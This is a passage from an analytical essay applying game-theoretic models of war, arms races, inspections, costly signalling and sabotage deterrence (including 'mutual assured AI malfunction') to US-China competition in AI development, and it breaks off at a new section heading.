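Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if the two sides have no secrets. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period, and both states value each period's payoff at 0.9 times the payoff of the period before, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 10. The declining state would win a war with a probability of 0.8 now but only 0.3 from the next period on. War costs each side 0.1 in every period from the time it starts.

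If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, per period, which is worth 7 in total. The rising state can offer it the whole prize today, worth 1. But from the next period on, the rising state would win a war 70 per cent of the time and could expect 0.6 per period from fighting, so it will never concede more than 0.4 per period. That concession is worth 4 when the next period begins, or 3.6 today. The best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + 3.6, or 4.6, which is less than the 7 expected from war, so the declining state attacks.

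Both states would prefer a permanent split of 75 to 25 over war. The split would be worth 7.5 to the declining state and 2.5 to the rising one, compared with 7 and 1 from fighting. The rising state would promise this today, but it would have reason to break the promise one period later, and the declining state knows that.

A smaller shift would leave room for peace:

| Declining state's later chance of winning | Best credible offer | Value of fighting now |
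|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 7 |

War is avoidable if the declining state's chance of winning later is above about 0.57. A state can therefore lose considerable power without attacking, as long as it doesn't lose too much at once.

A higher cost of war can also keep the peace, but it may have to be very high. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) uses a version of the model in which war has a single cost and the rising state makes all the offers. With the odds above, the declining state would stay at peace only if war cost it at least 7 out of a total prize of 10. At that cost it gains nothing by threatening to fight later, so the rising state can offer it everything today and nothing afterwards.

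Liu and Wen apply the model to trade wars and find that a wasteful arrangement can sometimes preserve peace. A rising country may keep barriers that hold back its own market, because a smaller market gives its rival less to fight over. They also cite Schram (2021), who shows that a declining state can use low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise instead of starting a war. American chip controls resemble this strategy, since they are meant to slow China without defeating it.

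In an AI race, either side can see itself as the declining state. The laggard may fear that the leader is about to automate AI research and leave it far behind, while the leader may fear that its methods will spread until its advantage is gone. The leader can promise not to exploit its future strength, and the laggard can promise not to speed up once the leader slows down, but no court or police force can enforce either promise. A deal may also change the balance of power, or become easier to break as AI improves.

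### From war to racing

Powell's model explains why a state might attack, which is a different decision from racing. A war ends the dispute, with the outcome decided at the current odds of winning. Racing is a costly way of arming during peace, and it ends the dispute only if one side gains a decisive advantage. Until then, both sides keep spending and negotiating.

The same commitment problem can produce a race under a few more assumptions. Suppose the declining state can keep its odds at 0.8 by spending 0.05 per period on racing, and that these odds let it negotiate for 0.8 of the prize. Racing is then worth 7.5, more than the 7 it could expect from war. If both states stopped racing and kept their word, the odds would stay the same and the declining state would have 8.

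But if it stops and its rival secretly continues, its odds fall to 0.3. It then gets 0.8 today and at most 0.4 in each later period, worth 4.4 in total. It should therefore stop racing only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will stop too. If racing reduced the state's payoff by 0.09 per period, for example because it was more dangerous, 75 per cent would be enough. If racing reduced the payoff by more than 0.1 per period, the state would rather fight than race, so a more dangerous race can make both restraint and war more attractive.

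These numbers apply if the declining state notices the secret sprint too late. If it could detect the sprint and start racing again before the odds changed much, it would lose little by trying a deal.

Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models arming in peacetime. States in the model choose in every period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, but they also give a state more weight in disputes over other matters. States can keep arms low by threatening to build more if the other side does, but they can't safely disarm completely because cheating matters more when stocks are small, as in his 2011 model.

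If AI capability works the way arms do in this model, a country has a reason to race even if it never expects to use AI in a war, because being ahead could get it better terms on trade or Taiwan. A deal that only slowed AI would leave those disputes open, so the country would still have a reason to want more capability.

Stafford and Trager object in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that repeated-game models such as Fearon's don't let arms or knowledge accumulate from one period to the next. In an AI race, what a country learns this year helps it next year, so cheating briefly can give it a lasting advantage.

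### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection is the obvious remedy for undetected cheating, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman explain that an inspector must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping the deal, but what the inspector sees may also help the rival defeat that state.

In the earlier example, A saves 0.1 by not racing. Suppose inspections would also show B where A is weak, reducing A's expected share of the prize from 0.6 to 0.45. A would lose 0.15 to save 0.1, so it would refuse. B would gain that 0.15 and could in principle compensate A. But once B had the information, it could demand better terms, and A couldn't take the information back. If the inspections reduced A's expected share by only 0.05, A would accept them. It would also accept the more intrusive inspections if it thought it would save 0.3 by not racing. A government that takes the risk of catastrophe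 more seriously should therefore be willing to reveal more.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq resisted inspections partly because they could help the United States overthrow its government. The interwar limits on capital ships needed no inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers once they could count each other's by satellite, without inspectors on the ground.

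For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy is mildest when inspectors only confirm that a data centre exists. A large one is hard to hide anyway, so admitting that it exists gives away little. Counting the chips inside reveals more, including how well a country has got around export controls. To find out whether those chips are training a new model or serving customers, inspectors would need records of what the chips are running, and detailed records could show a rival how the developer trains its models.

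Model weights are the hardest case for inspection. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but someone who gets access to model weights may be able to copy them. The copy has the same capability as the original, and the owner may never find out. Even a country that intended to keep a deal would therefore have reason to refuse third parties access to its weights, so China's refusal doesn't show that it plans to cheat.

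Inspectors could test a model without seeing its weights by giving it questions and tasks. The results would show roughly what the model can do, but a rival could also learn from them which attacks to prepare for, and a developer could keep its strongest model out of the test. An agreement to limit data centres and chips would probably be the easiest to verify, but it would be incomplete because developers can find ways to get more capability from the same chips.

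### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader might also pay its rival to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager's model shows why money may not work and what the leader could offer instead. In each period, a leader and a laggard decide whether to do research, which can produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery might create transformative AI. The country that makes that discovery gains in every later period, and the other loses.

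Suppose the leader offers to pay the laggard every year to stop its research. The leader would keep advancing until the laggard was too far behind to be a threat, and would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

The leader can share technology by giving the laggard an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gains knowledge as fast as the leader without paying for research. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. Because the laggard never falls too far behind, it can still threaten to race, and the leader has a lasting reason to keep sharing.

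A deal in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard agrees not to race works only if the gap between them is the right size. In one example that Stafford and Trager calculate, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. A leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers to stop sharing because it will probably win anyway. Both keep the deal when the gap is two discoveries. Higher stakes can help, since a leader with more to lose will share with a more distant rival.

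The value of ordinary AI progress also matters. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own. If it is very high, a deal is impossible however large the gap, because both countries want the income from their own discoveries. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue suggests that the value is high, which makes this kind of deal less likely.

Stafford and Trager find that these deals can survive imperfect monitoring. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that the leader would probably notice. Being able to cheat a little could even help by making the deal more attractive to the laggard.

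Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agree not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also help explain this restraint, and that some critics think civilian help spread weapons technology. The risk of spreading weapons technology is greater with AI, because a single model, such as Mythos, can serve both defenders and attackers, while a power station is quite different from a bomb.

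The deal would also do less for safety than a common slowdown. Accidents would be half as frequent as when both countries do research, but the leader would continue its research at full speed. The laggard would have to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. That would be hard for China, whose government has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The model also assumes that nobody knows which discovery will be the last one. If the laggard saw transformative AI coming, it would have good reason to start racing again just before it arrived.

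American chip policy looks a little like half of this bargain, since the US limits which chips it sells to China but China doesn't have to restrain its AI development in return. Trump has said he wants to sell China only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. China isn't very interested in these chips, however. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

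### The US-China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Later that month, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

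On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are a sensible place to start, because a country can explain how it tests a model without revealing the model.

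Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. On 19 November, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details.

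Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Checking would be difficult because an inspector would need to see some of a military's most secret systems to know whether a person had really approved an attack.

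It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced that it happened. In December, Free Press Journal said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It also cited a South China Morning Post report that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the Shenzhen summit. The officials may have met privately or postponed the talks.

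If the incident channel works, it could help with one kind of private information. When an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, the victim may suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Gong wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Each would still decide what to tell the other, which makes the channel easy to accept but means it can't prove that either side is restraining its AI development.

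None of the published commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

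## What does uncertainty about a rival's resolve do to a race?

If the United States and China exchange methods for testing AI models, each may learn something about the other's capability, but neither will learn how much the other would bear to avoid losing (its resolve) or what the other would do if it won. American intelligence could count every chip in China and still not know whether Beijing would accept second place.

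Restraint toward a beaten rival is different from restraint in the pace of development. A state can race as fast as possible and still leave its rival alone after winning.

A rival's resolve is hard to interpret because it can come from ambition or fear. A state will sacrifice a great deal to win if it wants to dominate, or if it expects to be dominated should it lose. These two kinds of state behave alike in a race but call for nearly opposite responses.

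### When firmness deters and when it frightens

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two explanations of how wars start. In both, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, war results from governments adopting a policy in the false belief that it will make the rival comply. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to keep the peace, and an aggressive rival sees weakness and demands more. In the spiral model, a state makes threats or builds up its forces to keep the peace, and a rival that only wanted safety becomes afraid and does the same.

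Study notes on adambrown.info summarise the two historical cases behind these models. Before the Second World War, the aggressors underestimated how willing other powers were to fight. States exaggerated each other's hostility before the First World War, even though they could have settled their differences.

Invented payoffs show why the same build-up can be right against one rival and harmful against another:

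| | Rival wants to dominate | Rival wants only safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Build up** | 3 | 1 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 4 |

With these numbers, a government should build up if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to want dominance. A wrong guess in either direction leaves it 3 worse off. But a government that wrongly holds back soon finds out, while one that wrongly builds up sees its rival arm in response and may conclude that it was right. Leaders tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they read the rival's response as hostility.

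The security dilemma, which Jervis analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), can start a spiral even when neither state misreads the other. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception, and treat "tragic" spirals from security competition separately. Better understanding should end the first kind but helps less with the second, because a state may correctly judge that its rival is probably peaceful and still be unwilling to risk its survival on that judgment.

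American officials who warn that slowing down would let China win are reasoning from the deterrence model. Rendall and colleagues, who argue that talk of a race can start one, are closer to the spiral model. The two sides disagree mainly about what the Chinese government wants, and studying the American build-up more closely won't settle that question.

A rival's intentions are also harder to read from its AI development than from its missiles. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that private companies lead much of AI development on their own timetables, so a foreign government may mistake a commercial decision for state policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study that found Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

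### How much trust is enough?

Suppose two states, A and B, are in a trust dilemma. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should hold back only if *p* is at least two thirds.

Two small doubts can together bring a state's confidence in its rival's restraint below that threshold. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is set on racing whatever happens. If that were A's only worry, it would see an 80 per cent chance of B holding back, and would hold back too. But B has doubts about A as well. If A thinks there is also a 20 per cent chance that a peaceful B will race out of fear, the probability that B holds back falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. This is below the threshold, so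 A races, as B feared it would.

Doubt can spread much further when some governments are more nervous than others. Suppose each state knows its own attitude but knows only these probabilities for its rival's:

| Rival's attitude | Probability | Confidence it needs before it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Set on racing | 10% | Never holds back |
| Very nervous | 10% | 95% |
| Nervous | 15% | 85% |
| Cautious | 65% | 67% |

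Because 10 per cent of possible rivals will race regardless, no state can be more than 90 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. A very nervous state needs more confidence than that, so it races too, which lowers the maximum to 80 per cent. That is too low for a nervous state, so it also races, and the maximum falls to 65 per cent. A cautious state needs slightly more than that, so every state races, although nine in ten would have preferred mutual restraint.

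If the chance of meeting a determined racer were 4 per cent instead, with a correspondingly higher chance of meeting a cautious state, every state except the determined racer could hold back. Small changes in suspicion can therefore have large effects, at least when governments reason this carefully. The example also suggests why secret intelligence can fail to calm a race. Even if A discovers that B is peaceful, A still has to worry about what B believes about A. A public agreement can help more than a private assurance because each side knows what the other has heard.

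### Signals that an aggressive state would not send

A government can announce that it only wants safety, but an aggressive government would say so too. An action is better evidence if it would hurt an aggressive government more than a peaceful one.

Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state sinks costs when it incurs them now, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to incur costs later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold it to. As Patell and Guest explain, mobilising troops in a crisis does both, because it costs money immediately and makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning.

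Fearon was writing about threats, so the signals he describes are meant to show resolve. They work well on a rival looking for weakness but badly on one that is already afraid. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied the opposite task, reassurance, in which a peaceful state gives up an advantage that an aggressive state would want to use.

Such a gesture must be large enough that an aggressive state would not gain by faking it. Suppose an aggressive state values racing alone at 6 instead of 3, and otherwise has the payoffs above. The race has two stages. Its rival holds back in the first stage, and does so in the second only if the state held back in the first. If the first stage carries a share *w* of the total stakes, pretending to be peaceful and then racing is worth 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*). Racing from the start is worth 6*w* + 2(1 − *w*). The state therefore does better by pretending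 unless *w* is at least two thirds.

Early good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intent if the largest gains come late, as they may in AI. In Gan's model, capability grows fastest near the end of the period, so an aggressive state could give up little by behaving well for the first year, while a peaceful state would have to risk most of what it had to lose to make a convincing gesture.

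Public spending on AI is a poor signal of intentions, because states that want to dominate and states that fear domination both spend heavily. Suppose 90 per cent of aggressive states and 80 per cent of fearful ones would do so. An observer who thought the two were equally likely should raise the probability of aggression only from 50 to 53 per cent after seeing heavy spending. Data centres also earn income, so building them isn't much of a sacrifice. Low spending would be more informative, lowering the probability to 33 per cent, but a fearful government is unlikely to fall behind just to show that it isn't aggressive.

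### What happens when rivals reveal their capability?

Capability is probably easier to reveal than intentions. Kreps argues that uncertainty is more dangerous than capability itself, and that the worst time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. She thinks getting through that period quickly could be safer, as long as governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and signs such as energy use.

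Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the problem because it makes companies cut corners. He observed in 2025 that outside testing before a release lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The trend was not uniform, since Anthropic later held back Mythos. Kreps also concedes that a state may lose by being open while its rival keeps secrets. A race gives states more reason to keep secrets, so her fast but transparent race may be hard to achieve.

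*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness can make a race either safer or more dangerous. It adds luck to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams trade safety for speed. The teams are now two states with enmity *η* between them, and each has a capability *x* between 0 and *μ*. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level.

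In the earlier model, the state with the higher performance always wins. In this one, a state whose performance is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the table, *F*(*c*) is the probability that the rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below *c*. No state can choose a safety level above 1.

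| What the states know | Safety level each state chooses |
|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | *μ*/(2*η*[*F*(*μ*) − *F*(0)]) |
| Their own capability only | The integral of *F*(*c*)^*η* up to its own capability *x*, divided by *F*(*x*)^*η* |
| Both capabilities | No general formula; it depends on the gap between them |

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning more. This is clearest when two states know they are exactly level, in which case the model gives a safety level of 2/(*ηm*). With enmity (*η*) at 0.9, they take every precaution when decisiveness (*m*) is 2, but choose a safety level of only 0.44 when it is 5 and 0.22 when it is 10.

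Solving for unequal states as well gives these risks of disaster when both capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9:

| Leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% |

As in *Racing to the Precipice*, revealing capability has two opposing effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Luck weakens the second effect, so in a fairly indecisive race, such as the one where *m* is 2, even equally capable states have little reason to cut safety.

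If each state knows only its own capability, strong states take more precautions and weak ones take fewer. In an example with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when *m* is below 6, and less dangerous above it. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win or cause a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. In the same example, the calculated disaster risk under complete ignorance is 1 per cent when *m* is 5, 11 per cent when it is 10, and 20 per cent when the better performer always wins.

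These results depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an AI race, the loser may also train dangerous models. If the loser's precautions mattered as much as the winner's, the 11 per cent risk would rise to 51 per cent. Each state would then bear the whole loss of speed from its own precautions but receive only part of the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for these forces in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the American programme became more secretive and spent far more on speed. It went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

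Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only four. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, long after it learned the truth, so mistaken fear explains only the start of the build-up. The model also concerns accidents with a new technology, which are a different danger from a larger stockpile.

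For AI, these results seem to count against openness, at least among the leading companies, which are close together. If predictable returns from more compute make the race decisive, publishing their progress could encourage them to cut corners. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves only if they can see each other's progress. The results differ because states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can watch each other and respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when states can make agreements. Openness therefore looks more useful as part of an agreement to slow down than as a substitute for one.

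### How badly does the laggard want to win?

Enmity in this model is similar to resolve, since it determines how much risk a state will accept to avoid losing. Both states are assumed to know the level of enmity. In practice, the leading state may know that its rival is a year behind but have little idea whether that rival will give up or take big risks to catch up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners on safety instead, because it sees that as its best chance. It would have less reason to do so if it caught up. Closing the gap can therefore reduce the shared risk, whereas in most cases in the table above the risk is highest when the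 states are level.

Uncertainty about a rival's resolve makes it hard to predict how American chip controls will affect safety. The controls might leave China so far behind that rushing would be pointless, or just close enough to gamble on rushing. Which happens depends partly on how much the Chinese government fears an American victory, which is what Washington finds hardest to observe.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can backfire when states are not yet using its riskiest versions. Suppose a state avoids a powerful system with a 20 per cent risk of disaster and uses a weaker one with a 5 per cent risk. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 12 per cent, the state may switch to it, more than doubling the risk it runs. If research cut that risk below 5 per cent, switching would make the state safer.

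### Can a leader show that it would not abuse its lead?

A laggard has less reason to gamble if it expects to survive losing the race. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that they would survive even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They adapt Fearon's signalling game, in which a state shows that it would fight, to model a leader showing that it would not crush its rival.

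The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. First it chooses a signal. The rival observes the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader acquires its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, and the rival would lose 100. A restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting its advantage. Without a reliable signal of the leader's type, the rival should attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 10 per cent.

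Sinking costs doesn't help a leader show that it is restrained. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 60, because it would also keep its chance to gain 50. Any loss large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one. Costs that the leader bears later regardless of what it does fail for the same reason.

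A leader can tie its hands by accepting in advance a penalty for exploiting its advantage. This can work if the penalty is at least 50. Both types of leader would accept it, and neither would then exploit its advantage, so the rival wouldn't need to know which type it faces. The signal would reveal the leader's type only in the special case where an aggressive leader would rather fight now than win and leave its advantage unused.

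Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, AI may increase the leading country's power so much that today's penalties become trivial. If the gain from exploitation were 1,000 instead of 50, the penalty would have to be 1,000 too, and other countries might no longer be able to impose it. Second, governments change. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may become less restrained once dominance is within reach. With the numbers above, a rival should attack if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that such a change will happen and lead to exploitation despite the penalty.

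However, rivals are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible. If they see only a 20 per cent chance that the leader will get one, they can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that the leader would exploit it. A signal well short of proof could then be enough to prevent a war.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their models follow, and Congress could gain more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. The wording would matter, because one earlier war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition. Such measures could also alarm a rival by suggesting that new weapons are close.

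Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the leader loses if it breaks its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Other ideas include weapons that can fire only after an attack and systems that disable American assets if the United States strikes first. These would need new technology and an extraordinary surrender of control. A powerful aggressor might also try to take its deposit back by force.

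Although the game concerns war, the same fear can drive a race. Patell and Guest note that frightened governments may develop AI recklessly to keep up. In the trust game above, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If it expected the winner to leave it secure, that outcome might be worth 1, and it could hold back if it were 50 per cent confident that its rival would too, rather than 67 per cent. A leader could therefore make restraint easier for its rival without first slowing its own development.

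## Can the threat of sabotage or attack restrain a race?

A state that doubts a leader's assurances can threaten to disable the leader's AI project if the project goes too far. For the threat to work, the leader must know which step would provoke a response, and its rival must be able to detect that step. The response must also leave the leader worse off than holding back would, and the leader must believe that it will come.

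Nuclear deterrence comes close to meeting these conditions. Everyone can recognise a missile attack, and warning systems can usually detect it and trace it to the country that launched it. The victim can still strike back, because it keeps some of its weapons on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find. If a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all.

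Retaliation would also be so destructive that even a small chance of it could deter an attack. If a successful first strike were worth 1 to the attacker and retaliation meant a loss of 100, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation would make the strike not worth making. Few threats against an AI project are anywhere near that severe.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to more open and destructive measures, up to missile strikes on data centres. Escalating in steps would give the target a chance to stop the project.

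Hendrycks and colleagues claim that deterrence by threat of sabotage is already the default. They argue that powerful states could disable the huge data centres frontier AI depends on, and that no great power would let a rival gain complete control over frontier AI. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage with or without a treaty. Governments could make the situation more stable by explaining which projects alarm them, letting rivals see more of their AI development, and not hardening their data centres against attack.

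Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that seven features of nuclear deterrence are all missing or doubtful for AI. For example, a state may not know who attacked it, or may be unable to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these two features matter only for retaliation, whereas MAIM is about acting before a rival succeeds, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can indeed stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, because the target doesn't know whose limit it has crossed and may punish the wrong country.

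Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state and the project costs 2. The state will go ahead unless its rival has at least an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If being caught also brought a penalty of 10, a 40 per cent chance would be enough to deter it, but heavier penalties make war more likely.

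Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because that state would have to spend time and money protecting its project and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a more modest claim than the original proposal's, since the threat would make racing slower and more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

### Where is the limit?

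AI development has no event like a missile launch that would clearly trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a leader could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. That is a clearer limit than "AGI", but a country could approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents arguably already show the early stages of AI improving AI. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one month and 65 per cent the next, a rival would have no obvious day to act.

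Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but the possibility probably makes it more cautious.

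These examples show that a vague limit can deter, but in both cases the other side can easily stay well away from it. AI companies would find it harder to stay away from a limit on automated research, because they make money by building better models and have strong reasons to use AI for that work every day. The limit may also need to change as AI improves, which makes it even harder for rivals to agree on where it is.

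A clear limit would help little if a state could cross it and reach superintelligence before anyone reacted. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could set an earlier limit if necessary. An earlier limit would leave more time to respond, but it would also cover less obviously dangerous projects, so a threat to attack them would be harder to believe.

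### Could a rival see the project and stop it?

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a country might hide some of its data centres underground or spread its training across many sites. Even if it did neither, a rival could misjudge how dangerous its models were. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that spying would work, because security at most laboratories is weak and intelligence agencies already have orders to watch their rivals' technology. Delaney broadly agrees, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have good information about an American project without seeing why it mattered.

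Intelligence agencies may also raise false alarms. Suppose a rival starts a threatening project in 5 per cent of years. Suppose also that the agencies detect such a project 90 per cent of the time, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. A government might accept those odds for a small act of sabotage, but would be unlikely to accept them for a missile strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, questions whether intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

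Sabotage may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. According to the RAND essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They add that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

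Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting all of this would slow a project considerably. They would also treat a refusal to stay vulnerable as evidence of hostile intentions. This inference is risky because states and companies have innocent reasons to improve security. Anthropic delayed its training partly to improve security, and better protection against a rival's saboteurs also keeps out criminals and terrorists. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. A government that adopted this policy would leave its most dangerous models easier for anyone to steal.

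A commenter who defends MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model's weights could itself be a response, since it would reduce the leader's advantage without destroying anything. Theft would be less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it would give a second country a dangerous model. That might restore the balance of power without slowing development.

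*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises another difficulty with hardened projects. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer work, a rival can threaten only missile strikes. It would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war, and the leader might well bet that the rival would do nothing.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

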